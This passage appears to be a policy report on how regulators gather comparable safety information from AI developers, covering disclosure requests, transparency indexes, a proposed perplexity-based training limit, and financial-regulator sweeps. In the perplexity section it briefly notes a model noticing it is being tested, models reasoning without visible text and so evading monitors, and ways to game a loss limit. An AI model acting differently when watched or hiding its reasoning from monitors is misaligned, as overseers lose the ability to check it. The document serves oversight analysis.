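The British government's request before the Bletchley Park summit was an early attempt at a common set of questions. In the autumn of 2023 it asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas:

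- how they would scale up capabilities responsibly, including what they would do if a model became too dangerous
- model evaluations and red-teaming
- reporting on models and sharing information
- security, including the security of model weights
- ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- labels or other identifiers for AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
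- controls on training data

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published replies by the week before the summit. That was a good response to a voluntary request with a short deadline, and it put into public view much information that had been scattered or unpublished.

The replies were essays, though. The government had specified topics but not units, dates or denominators, so companies decided how much to write under each heading and whether to describe their current practices or their plans. The government also published a paper on good practice in the nine areas. Researchers brought together by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge compared the six replies with that paper and found gaps at every company and large differences between companies.

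Such a comparison also has to score practices that a company doesn't mention. In a voluntary reply, the company may lack the practice or may simply not have described it. Scoring these omissions as missing practices favors companies that write longer replies. Yes-or-no questions would have resolved many of these cases.

Similar efforts followed the request. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which gave anyone comparing companies later a more definite document to look for. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The reporting framework has about 40 questions under seven headings, including risk identification, content provenance and research. About 20 organisations,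 including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, filed reports in the first round.

Identical questions and public answers in a common format improved on the British request. But most of the questions ask how an organisation does something, which invites a paragraph in reply. The answers generally cover the whole organisation, so a company with thirty AI products can describe the practice it follows for the best-protected one. The respondents ranged from frontier developers to firms that mainly build on other companies' models, and a question about risk means something different to each. The OECD doesn't audit the answers. The reports are a convenient way to learn what a company is willing to say about itself, but a regulator would struggle to use them to rank even the four large American developers.

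### Two independent indexes

People outside government have tried to score such material, and their results give some evidence of how far question design can help. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, divides disclosure into 100 indicators, each with written criteria and a score of one or zero. One indicator covers whether the developer reveals how much computing power it used in training.

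| Edition | Companies | How the researchers got the information | Mean score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Searched public documents | 37 | 12–54 |
| May 2024 | 14, of 19 asked | Asked companies for reports, then scored them | 58 | 33–85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Company reports, or their own search where a company sent none | About 40 | 14–95 |

In the first edition, two researchers separately scored all 1,000 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on about 85 per cent before discussing the rest. That is probably close to the best agreement possible for yes-or-no questions with published criteria, but it still leaves about 15 debatable points per company. A gap of three or four points between two developers therefore means very little, though the gap between 14 and 95 is clearly significant.

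The rise from 37 to 58 is harder to interpret than it looks. In 2024 the companies revealed information that had not been public before on nearly 17 indicators each, on average, because the researchers had asked them for it. Asking was useful in itself, but it means that the two means come from different methods. The second mean also leaves out the five companies that declined. If those five had scored 37 each, the mean for all 19 would have been

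(14 × 58 + 5 × 37) / 19 ≈ 52.

By the 2025 edition, the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI to the sample. They concluded that transparency had declined. They may well be right, but the 18-point fall combines changes in conduct, in the questions and in which companies were answering. A regulator that plans to repeat a sweep should keep at least some questions unchanged, even when it has thought of better ones.

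The index also measures disclosure, not safety. A developer could earn a point for a clear account of a feeble practice.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tries to grade safety itself. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts grades each company from A to F, using public evidence and a survey of the companies. The survey covers matters that companies seldom publish in full, such as how they treat whistleblowers. In the first edition, published in December 2024, the best of six companies got a C. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five were in the D range.

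Five of those eight companies answered the survey. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, and all three got low grades. Perhaps companies with poor practices prefer not to answer, or perhaps experts give low grades when they have little information. The grades can't distinguish between these explanations, though a compulsory request could. Expert grading has an advantage over counting indicators, because an expert can tell a serious safety framework from a superficial one that meets the same indicators. But another panel might grade the same framework differently, and readers can't check a judgement as easily as they can check whether a number appears in a document.

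### Perplexity as a common number

If every developer measured one quantity in the same way, many of these difficulties would disappear. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposed such a quantity for comparing developers. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a test text of T tokens, the log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

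L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it),

and the perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69. Lower is better. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and behaving well.

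Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better pretraining, so a measure of pretraining can give warning of capabilities that nobody is testing for yet. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he says he expects more such capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass each limit until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea a week later, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't propose a first limit or name anyone to check compliance.

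OpenAI also published its own figures, which fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a two-segment line to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent pace, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's window in about two and a half months, so a limit set there would soon matter.

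On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's losses in return in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, had a loss of 0.761, and Claude Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237. These losses can't be compared to judge which company was ahead, because OpenAI had tested its models on a sample of its own code, while Anthropic had used its own data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

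Dividing by the number of tokens, T, can make scores misleading even on identical text. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 5,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, they score 1.00 and 0.80 per token. That difference is about as large as OpenAI's published improvement from GPT-3.5 to its newest models. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.20 for both. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment is easy, which is true if the rule requires it.

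When a company changes how it splits text into tokens, its own figures can also become harder to compare over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it adopted with GPT-4o. He still thinks the figures are valuable, and argues that at first the trend within one company's models matters more than comparisons between companies.

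A shared test would remove most of these differences. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could build a common dataset fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a model that had seen it in training would predict it too well.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, an objection that would remain even with a perfect test. The table combines the losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, as 机器之心 reports them.

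| Model | Loss, on its own company's scale | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound.

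He also argues that a limit on loss would be easy to evade, since a developer can raise a model's loss without making the finished product worse, and customers don't buy a model for its loss score. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch anything that crude, and worry more about cases where nobody can say whether a change in training counts as cheating.

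Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is riskier. Anthropic ran an automated test of misbehaviour on four recent models, and scores fell (lower is better) as the pretrained models got larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects better pretraining to improve the monitors too.

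He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded assessors would check the results on unreleased models. But scores on a capability index can also be hard to compare. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the three-point gap between Fable 5.2 (179.4) and GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4) could come from the settings. Anthropic adapted its index from one built by the research group Epoch AI and added many internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a reference entry on the group, warns that the two versions' scores aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can also train for the benchmarks.

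Kaplan is right, I think most readers of the table would agree, that loss alone would make a poor limit.

The figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 are enough to show that. The number is more useful as one field in a questionnaire. Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple limit if a reasonable third party oversaw it, and they treat the gaps as a reason to add other measures. Developers also have less reason to distort the number if a regulator only collects it than if the regulator stops training when it gets too low.

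However, neither loss nor a capability index measures safety practice, such as how well a developer guards its weights. These numbers could help a regulator decide which models to ask about, now that computing power has become a weaker guide. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run.

### Standard questions and tailored ones

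Standard questions work best when companies do roughly the same thing, and frontier developers don't always. Some offer their models only through their own servers, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. The question "How do you monitor use of your model?" suits the first group. A company that has published its weights can't see most of the use, so it will answer "not applicable", which is accurate but doesn't show the regulator how the company handles the risk.

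Developers also use different training methods. Kolt and colleagues note that documentation may need to be tailored to the model, and that understanding a model trained on human feedback requires detailed information about the feedback and the reward system built from it. Asking every developer for those details would burden companies that train in other ways, and might miss what matters most about their models.

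Tailored questions address each company's actual risks more closely, but the answers are hard to compare. If the regulator asks one developer about insider theft and another about misuse by customers, and finds a weakness at each, it has learned something useful about both but still can't tell which is more careful. Tailoring also requires the regulator to know a good deal about each company before it writes the questions, and it may be sending the request because it lacks that knowledge.

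One way round this is to ask every developer about the same risk and let each describe its own method. A regulator could ask how each developer would learn that someone was using its model to attack a hospital's network, how long that would take, and when it last tested the procedure. A company that runs its model on its own servers might describe automated monitoring, while one that publishes weights might have to say that it would learn from the news. The regulator could still compare the two answers.

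For most sweeps, the best arrangement is probably a short core of common questions with tailored follow-ups. The core would have fields like those in the evaluator example, the same for every company and every year. The follow-ups would depend on the answers. For example, a developer that reported three problems and no changes would have to explain what happened to each problem. The regulator should compare companies only on the core, because a company that is asked more follow-up questions will usually end up with more faults on record.

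## What sweeps of financial firms found, with and without checking the answers

Even a well-designed form collects only what a company's staff know and are willing to write down. The best measured evidence of how much this leaves out comes from American securities regulators, who in several sweeps had both the firms' own account of a practice and records such as emails or trades. None of these sweeps was an experiment, and their topics and methods differ too much to estimate an average effect of checking the answers. The differences between them are still useful, because they include firms that were hiding their faults as well as firms that didn't know they had any.

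### The secret trading deals of 2003

Mutual funds pool money from many investors and usually price their shares once a day, at 4 p.m. in New York. If a fund holds Japanese shares, their last Tokyo prices are about 14 hours old by then. A trader who sees American markets rise during the day can guess that Japanese shares will rise too, buy into the fund at the old price and sell soon afterwards. This is called market timing. Suppose a fund has 10 million shares priced at $10, but its holdings are worth $10.20 a share. A trader puts in $10 million and gets a million new shares. When the price is updated, the fund is worth $112 million, or about $10.18 for each of its 11 million shares. The trader has gained about $180,000 at the other investors' expense.

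Market timing is legal in itself, but many funds told investors that they limited it, for example to four trades a year. GAO's *Mutual Fund Trading Abuses* (2005), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how the firms that managed these funds secretly exempted favoured customers, some of whom made hundreds of trades a year. In return, the customers often agreed to leave other money with the firm, which increased the fees it earned.

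The SEC typically examined fund companies every two to five years, but it missed these deals because its examiners didn't look for them. They thought other areas, such as the funds' own trading, carried more risk, and that a manager wouldn't tolerate a practice that lowered returns and drove investors away. Company officials also told them that "market timing police" had the problem under control. The examiners had access to each firm's records, yet they caught almost none of the deals. A regulator could make the same mistake about AI developers, which have an obvious commercial reason to guard their model weights but might still guard them badly.

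The "police" did exist, and in most of the 11 enforcement cases that GAO reviewed, compliance staff had found evidence of the deals, in some cases as early as 1998, but other officials overruled them. Some compliance staff kept separate lists of customers who could exceed the limits. In January 2003 one compliance officer told the chief executive that their company was a "timer-friendly complex". The companies' statements to the SEC were therefore true but incomplete. An examiner who interviewed the compliance staff, or compared a few months of trades with the published limits, would probably have learned the rest.

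More thorough examinations might not have helped if the examiners had kept the same priorities. SEC guidance generally limited them to requesting a sample of internal audit reports, and staff argued that companies might stop auditing themselves properly if the SEC read everything. GAO disagreed, noting that other financial regulators routinely asked for such reports. But the internal studies that documented the deals didn't come from audit departments, and the responsible SEC office said it wouldn't have requested studies of market timing anyway, because it saw the risk as low. GAO proposed testing controls at a sample of companies even in areas that seem safe.

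There had been warnings about market timing. In a 2002 study, the economist Eric Zitzewitz estimated that the practice cost fund investors nearly $5 billion a year, and suggested that some managers might be profiting from it. In early 2003 an insider at a Boston fund company gave the SEC's local office documents about uncontrolled timing. The office decided that they didn't show a violation of federal law and took no action. Cutler (2003), then the SEC's head of enforcement, said in *Oral Statement Concerning Recent Commission Activity to Combat Misconduct* that the SEC received about 1,000 tips, complaints and other messages from the public every working day. The first case came after a hedge fund insider went to New York's attorney general, who announced it in early September 2003.

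On 4 September the SEC sent compulsory requests to 88 of the largest fund groups, which held about 90 per cent of the industry's assets, and to 34 brokers. They also covered late trading, which means placing an order after 4 p.m. and getting that day's 4 p.m. price. Late trading is always illegal, unlike market timing. Two months later, *Recent Commission Activity to Combat Misconduct Relating to Mutual Funds* (Cutler, 2003) gave Congress the preliminary results.

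| Topic | Policies and general statements | Evidence of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Market timing at fund groups | More than 90% appeared to have active programmes to monitor trading | 50% appeared to have deals that let certain customers time their funds |
| Late trading at brokers | More than 75% reported policies against it | More than 25% reported that customers had placed or confirmed orders after 4 p.m. at the 4 p.m. price |
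| Late trading at fund groups | Almost 90% said they knew of none | Emails from about 10% referred to possible cases |

The figures on market timing are the strongest evidence of a gap between what firms said and what they did. Since 90 per cent of the fund groups had a monitoring programme and 50 per cent had a deal that exempted someone from monitoring, at least 40 per cent, or about 35 companies, must have had both. A regulator that asked only about monitoring would have passed almost the whole industry. The figures on late trading are weaker evidence, because the brokers that reported late orders could mostly have been the ones without a policy, and the fund groups with suspicious emails could have been the ones that didn't deny knowing of any late trading.

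It is also hard to tell how much the documents added to the written answers, because Cutler didn't separate the fund groups that admitted their deals from those whose deals were found in their documents. Some brokers were surprisingly frank. One reported that its system took orders until 5:30 p.m. at the 4 p.m. price, and two others had accepted them until 4:15. But evidence of some of the worst conduct came from documents. Almost 30 per cent of the brokers had documents indicating that they had helped market timers, and three had apparently split customers' orders into smaller ones to avoid detection. Few brokers would volunteer that in reply to a general question about their policies.

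The firms were also answering during a scandal, when a former customer or a frightened colleague could easily expose a false reply, yet some answers were still incomplete two months later. In October an executive at Fred Alger, another fund company, pleaded guilty to tampering with evidence after telling subordinates to delete emails that investigators had subpoenaed. A regulator that sends out a routine questionnaire would probably get less candid answers than the SEC did. The estimate of 50 per cent, which GAO later gave as half of the 80 largest companies, could be too low if some companies hid their deals, or too high if some of the apparent deals were harmless.

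In two months the sweep gave the SEC an estimate of how common the deals were, which years of examinations had not done. The deals existed at about half of the companies, so the SEC had reason to change the rules for everyone, whereas it could have simply punished the companies involved if there had been only two or three. It went on to require every fund to appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to the board.

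However, the SEC knew what to ask only because of the tip. If it had sent the same companies a general questionnaire about compliance in 2002, most would presumably have described their monitoring programmes. Comparing the sweep with the earlier examinations is therefore a little unfair to the examinations, because the SEC had a much better question to ask in the sweep. The SEC found examiners indispensable when they had the same question, and sent them to dozens of firms to inspect records and interview staff. The European Commission's requests of August 2026 likewise followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

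Checking records does not always expose a false answer, because the records may be false too. NASD, the brokers' regulator before FINRA, also missed the late trading. It had given its examiners no specific guidance on late trading, but according to GAO, NASD officials said some brokers had also set up fictitious accounts or falsified documents.

SEC examiners had been asking company officials orally about compliance problems since the last visit, but staff weren't confident that they were hearing about all of them. From November 2003, examiners asked for a written summary. They had also begun to use scorecards for 13 areas of risk, such as personal trading by insiders. GAO welcomed the scorecards but warned that they could miss serious risks in areas the SEC hadn't thought of, as had happened with the secret deals.

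### The missed discounts

The fund companies' compliance staff knew about the secret deals. In another sweep from the same period, most of the firms probably did not know how often they were making a mistake.

Many mutual funds charged a sales fee of up to 5.75 per cent and reduced it for larger purchases, often starting at $50,000. To qualify, investors could usually add together what they and their close relatives held in the same family of funds. Someone who put $30,000 into each of two funds in the same family on the same day might therefore owe 4.75 per cent of $60,000, or $2,850. A broker that treated the purchases separately would charge 5.75 per cent on each, or $3,450 in total.

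NASD noticed in several routine examinations that brokers might not be applying these discounts properly, so this time examinations of single firms led to a sweep. Between November 2002 and January 2003, examiners went to 43 brokers, which together held about half of the industry's customer accounts. The *Joint SEC/NASD/NYSE Report of Examinations of Broker-Dealers* (2003) describes how they sampled an average of 218 fund purchases at each broker and worked out from the broker's own records whether the customer had qualified for a discount.

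They reviewed more than 9,000 purchases and found 5,515 that appeared to qualify. In 1,757 of these, or 32 per cent, the customer hadn't received the discount or had paid some other unnecessary charge. The average loss was $364, and the largest was $10,289. Three brokers had missed the discount on every qualifying purchase in the sample, and only two had applied it to all of them.

In January 2003, while the examinations were still going on, the SEC and NASD also wrote to every broker that dealt with the public to ask whether it was complying with its own procedures and NASD's rules on discounts. Most of the brokers that sold these funds replied that their procedures were adequate and that they were complying. A few said they weren't or left the question blank. Yet 41 of the 43 brokers that examiners visited had missed at least one discount.

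These results don't strictly contradict each other, because brokers answering the letter reported on their compliance, while the examiners counted trades. A broker with sensible procedures and a few mistakes could truthfully have said that it complied. But a regulator with only those answers would have concluded that the industry was doing reasonably well, even though customers were missing perhaps a fifth to a third of the discounts they had earned.

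Most of the brokers don't seem to have been lying, and the examiners thought many of the failures were unintentional. In 44 per cent of the failures, the broker hadn't linked a customer's purchases or holdings within the same family of funds, and in another 21 per cent it hadn't linked those of relatives. Most of the 43 brokers had no automated system to help staff find related accounts. A firm can't report an error it hasn't noticed, so heavier fines for false answers would have done little, except perhaps to make brokers check before they replied. Similarly, an AI developer couldn't report that its monitoring software was skipping some conversations if it hadn't noticed.

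The brokers' written procedures were a better guide than one might expect, provided that someone read them closely. Of the 43 brokers, 37 had procedures on discounts, so merely having some meant little. The details were more informative. Nine of the ten brokers with the fewest missed discounts had specific procedures both for combining a customer's holdings and for customers who promised to buy more later. Five of the ten with the most missed discounts had nothing specific on either. (The ranking uses the number of missed discounts, not the rate, so it partly reflects how many trades the examiners sampled.)

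The regulators warned that they couldn't extrapolate from 43 brokers to the industry. About 2,000 sold these funds, and at the pace of the first sweep, three regulators would have needed almost twelve years to examine them all. NASD instead ordered the brokers to review their own trades from 2001 and 2002, using a sampling method it had developed with the SEC. The regulators' announcement of the results, reprinted by Mondo Visione, gives a rate of about one missed discount in five and an average loss of $243. NASD estimated that brokers owed investors at least $86 million, which at $243 each would be about 350,000 trades.

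It is tempting to treat the gap between 32 and 20 per cent as the share of faults that firms conceal when they check themselves. Brokers did have a motive to find fewer, because they had to refund every overcharge. But the two reviews covered different trades. The examiners had deliberately picked purchases that were likely to qualify, including those of the customers who brought in the most revenue, and these customers may well have had more accounts to connect. Suppose that brokers miss 10 per cent of the discounts in simple cases and 40 per cent in complicated ones. If three-quarters of the examiners' trades were complicated but only a third of the brokers' were, the two rates would be

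- examiners: 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 10 = 32.5 per cent
- brokers: 0.33 × 40 + 0.67 × 10 ≈ 20 per cent

even if everyone counted honestly.

The self-reviews also covered many more small brokers than the examiners' sample did. In that sample, the median rate of missed discounts was 21 per cent at small brokers and 31 per cent at large ones. The examiners may also have counted too many failures, because some customers might have declined to tell the broker about their relatives' accounts, and most brokers kept no record of such refusals. The effect of self-reporting on the rate is probably between zero and 12 percentage points, and the published figures can't narrow that range. To measure the effect, NASD would have had to recheck a random selection of the trades the brokers had reviewed.

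Still, the self-reviews came much closer to the examiners' results than the January letters did, although brokers produced both. In January brokers had to say whether they complied, while for the self-reviews they had to draw a sample by NASD's method, look at each trade and report a count. This may be the most useful lesson for a regulator with a small staff. An AI regulator could require every developer to draw 200 alerts from its misuse monitoring by a fixed rule and report how many a person had reviewed within a day. It could then recheck 20 of them at each company, or 240 alerts for a dozen developers.

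### Two cybersecurity sweeps

The SEC's cybersecurity sweeps are closer to what AI regulators want to know, since they also concern protection against theft. In 2014, SEC staff questioned 57 brokers and 49 investment advisers, fewer than 2 per cent of registered brokers and fewer than 1 per cent of advisers, according to Bank Systems & Technology. The staff interviewed key employees and read documents, but did not check whether the firms' defences were technically sufficient. Vedder Price's *SEC and FINRA Issue Results of Cybersecurity Examinations* gives the main figures.

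| Practice | Brokers | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Written information security policy | 93% | 83% |
| Periodic risk assessments across the firm | 93% | 79% |
| Some use of encryption | 98% | 91% |
| Security requirements in contracts with suppliers | 72% | 24% |
| Insurance against losses from cyber incidents | 58% | 21% |

These answers were of some use. The gap between brokers and advisers over suppliers' contracts is too wide to dismiss, and advisers had little reason to understate what they did. Firms were also fairly open about being attacked, with 88 per cent of brokers and 74 per cent of advisers reporting attacks on themselves or through their suppliers. But "some use of encryption" could describe a firm that encrypts every customer record or one that encrypts a single laptop. The law firm Morrison & Foerster (2015) also complained that the SEC hadn't made clear which of these rates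 it found satisfactory, or where it expected 100 per cent. Firms could compare themselves with the average, but that might have been poor.

In a second sweep, from September 2015 to June 2016, the SEC examined a different set of 75 firms and did more to test whether they followed their policies. The SEC's *National Exam Program Risk Alert* of August 2017 reports that all the brokers, all the funds and nearly all the advisers now had written policies on protecting customers' information. But staff found at least one problem in the vast majority of the examinations. Some firms required annual reviews of customer protection but held them less often. Others required all employees to take security training but did nothing about those who didn't. Some used operating systems too old to receive security patches, or were slow to fix high-risk weaknesses their own tests had found.

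It would be easy to conclude that testing turned a pass rate of around 90 per cent into a failure rate of around 90 per cent, but the figures don't measure the same thing. The first concerns one document, and the second concerns any problem at all. If examiners check 20 separate controls and each has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 per cent.

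A firm could therefore fall into the "vast majority" even if its security was good overall. The SEC also reported the first sweep's results in percentages and the second's mostly in words, and the two samples had no firms in common.

The kinds of fault found are better evidence than the rates. Reading a training policy won't reveal that half the staff skipped the training. An interview might, if the examiner asked someone who knew. An old operating system or an unfixed weakness is even easier to miss on paper, because the firm's documents may well describe the updates it intended to make. The equivalent for AI developers would be a company recording an outside evaluator's warning and assigning it to someone, but never acting on it.

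The SEC thought that firms' preparedness had improved between the sweeps, and it probably had, somewhat. But the SEC had published a sample of its questions with the first sweep, and any firm could use them as a list of documents to write. Written policies would be likely to spread whether firms were improving their security or preparing for the next visit. Only the tests of practice could help to distinguish the two, and the SEC hadn't run comparable tests in 2014.

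### FINRA on cybersecurity and crypto advertising

FINRA ran its own cybersecurity sweep in 2014 and published a 46-page report in February 2015, the same day the SEC released its first results. It wanted to understand the threats brokers faced, their weak points and appetite for risk, and how they managed the threats, and to share what it learned. FINRA also drew on a 2011 survey of 224 brokers and on visits to firms in 2010 and 2011. According to Vedder Price, the report consists largely of case studies and effective practices, such as ending a supplier's network access as soon as its contract ends.

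A sweep meant to collect good practices needs less validation. If a broker exaggerates how well it controls its suppliers, other brokers can still copy the control it described, but the report would be a poor basis for judging how many brokers were secure. AI regulators often want the same letter to produce both a collection of good practices and a measure of who follows them, and the measure takes far more checking.

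FINRA's later sweep on crypto assets did produce a violation rate. In November 2022 it asked certain brokers that promoted crypto assets to the public for their advertisements, app screens and other communications. FINRA (2024) reviewed more than 500 of these and found potential substantive violations of its rule on fair communication in about 70 per cent. Some communications suggested that crypto assets worked like cash, and others misled customers about whether the federal scheme that protects brokerage accounts covered crypto assets.

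The firms had written this material for their customers, so FINRA could check their conduct directly without visiting them. If it had asked the same brokers whether their advertising was fair and balanced, it is unlikely that 70 per cent would have said no. A regulator can sometimes validate answers with little effort by choosing a topic where the response includes the evidence. An AI regulator could similarly request the instructions that developers give their outside evaluators, or the notices they send to customers whose accounts they close for misuse.

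The 70 per cent figure is a share of communications, not firms. FINRA said in its press release that a handful of firms had distributed most of the problematic material. For example, three firms might send in 300 communications, all faulty, while seven others send in 200, of which 50 are faulty. The overall rate would be 70 per cent (350 of 500), but the rate at the seven other firms would be only 25 per cent. FINRA had also chosen firms that actively promoted crypto, and it still had to evaluate the potential violations it found. The sweep therefore provides little evidence about brokers in general.

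This problem could be worse with a dozen AI developers. One company with millions of users might account for most of the incidents in a pooled total, so a regulator that published only the total would mainly be describing that company.

### Sweeps on the use of AI

In 2023 the SEC also asked several investment advisers for information about AI, in a sweep of firms that use the technology rather than build it. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Exam Sweep Probes Investment Advisers’ Use of AI* (2024) lists the topics, which included marketing documents, the models advisers used to manage clients' portfolios, outside suppliers, staff training and back-up plans for system failures. Mintz's *The US Securities & Exchange Commission Targets AI on Multiple Fronts* (2023) adds that the questions covered which people and governing bodies were responsible for AI, and describes the questions as relevant to almost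 any use of AI by a broker or adviser.

The details came out because a compliance consultancy obtained one of the letters, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Probes Investment Advisers’ Use of AI*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Neither the SEC nor FINRA appears to have announced a sweep devoted to AI in 2025 or 2026, but the SEC could have run one that nobody leaked. FINRA started a sweep in October 2025, but it covered share offerings by small companies with foreign operations. In January 2026, FINRA invited brokers to describe how they were approaching AI agents, as InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported.

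The SEC is instead taking up AI in its regular examinations. It plans to scrutinise financial firms' use of AI to make sure they are protected against cyberattacks, according to Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*. *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) lists "super intelligence threats" among the coming year's examination subjects. In July, *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, 2026) reported an industry survey in which 85 per cent of respondents called AI their top compliance concern, up from 57 per cent a year earlier. Examiners who visit an investment adviser can test how it supervises an AI model it has bought, but they will learn little about how the model's developer tested it or who can copy its weights.

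## What competition, consumer and privacy reviews of AI developers produced

Before the European Commission sent its letters in August 2026, regulators in Britain, the United States and South Korea had questioned several AI developers at once. These regulators were responsible for competition, consumer protection or personal data, so most of their questions had little to do with weight security or dangerous capabilities. But they questioned OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, among others. The reviews therefore give some idea of what a regulator can get from these companies, how much of it the public sees, and how long that takes.

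### The British review of foundation models

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began its review on 4 May 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. Its launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), sets out three themes: competition between foundation model developers, the effect of the models on other markets such as search and office software, and consumer protection. The CMA planned to read existing research, hold meetings, and send "short information requests" to AI labs, suppliers of computing power and data, customers, investors and academics. Anyone else had four weeks to submit comments.

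Answers were voluntary because the CMA chose a general review over a formal market study, a choice that Bristows' *The CMA puts AI under the microscope* describes as rare. Such a review also has no statutory time limit, according to Mondaq. If the evidence had worried the CMA, it could have moved on to a market study and then to an investigation that might have ended with an order to sell part of a business, so companies had a reason to cooperate. They also had a reason to word their answers carefully, since the CMA warned that it might use their information in enforcement or share it with other regulators.

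The CMA published its first report on 18 September 2023 (Mishcon de Reya, *The CMA's plans to mitigate a "winner takes all dynamic"*, 2024), four and a half months after launching the review, which is fast for a review of a whole industry. The main result was a set of proposed principles, including that developers should have continuing access to data and computing power and that customers should be able to switch between models. The CMA had said from the start that it wouldn't publish summaries of the evidence it received and that it would redact or aggregate confidential material, so readers couldn't compare OpenAI's answers with Google's.

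The CMA published an update, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), on 11 April 2024, and Hogan Lovells notes that a longer technical report came out five days later. In the update, the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chip company Nvidia. It included a map, with names, of the partnerships linking these six to model developers. The CMA worried that a few large companies could restrict rivals' access to computing power and data, steer customers towards their own models, and use partnerships to extend their power.

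The map is probably the review's best-known product, but the CMA may not have needed information requests to draw much of it. The CMA found the agreements it cites individually in company announcements and press reports, which is also why it could publish the names.

The CMA then turned to individual deals. It had invited comments in December 2023 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Between July and October 2024 it opened merger inquiries into Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection and into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It had closed all three by January 2025, and in March 2025 it dropped the Microsoft–OpenAI case after concluding that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. The review helped the CMA decide which deals to examine, but despite its general concern about partnerships, the CMA made no finding against any of the four deals and imposed no conditions.

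For someone interested in safety practices, the review shows very little. The CMA excluded the risks of artificial general intelligence and "wider issues of AI alignment", along with data protection and harmful online content, because it thought other authorities were better placed to deal with them. In 2024 it repeated that debates about safety were not directly within its remit. The closest it came was the consumer theme, under which it wanted to know whether companies' practices and incentives were leading to "accurate and safe" models. It was thinking mainly of false or misleading information. The lack of findings about stolen weights or help with weapons is therefore no evidence that developers handled these risks well. (The British government asked about them separately that autumn, in its request for safety policies.)

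### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

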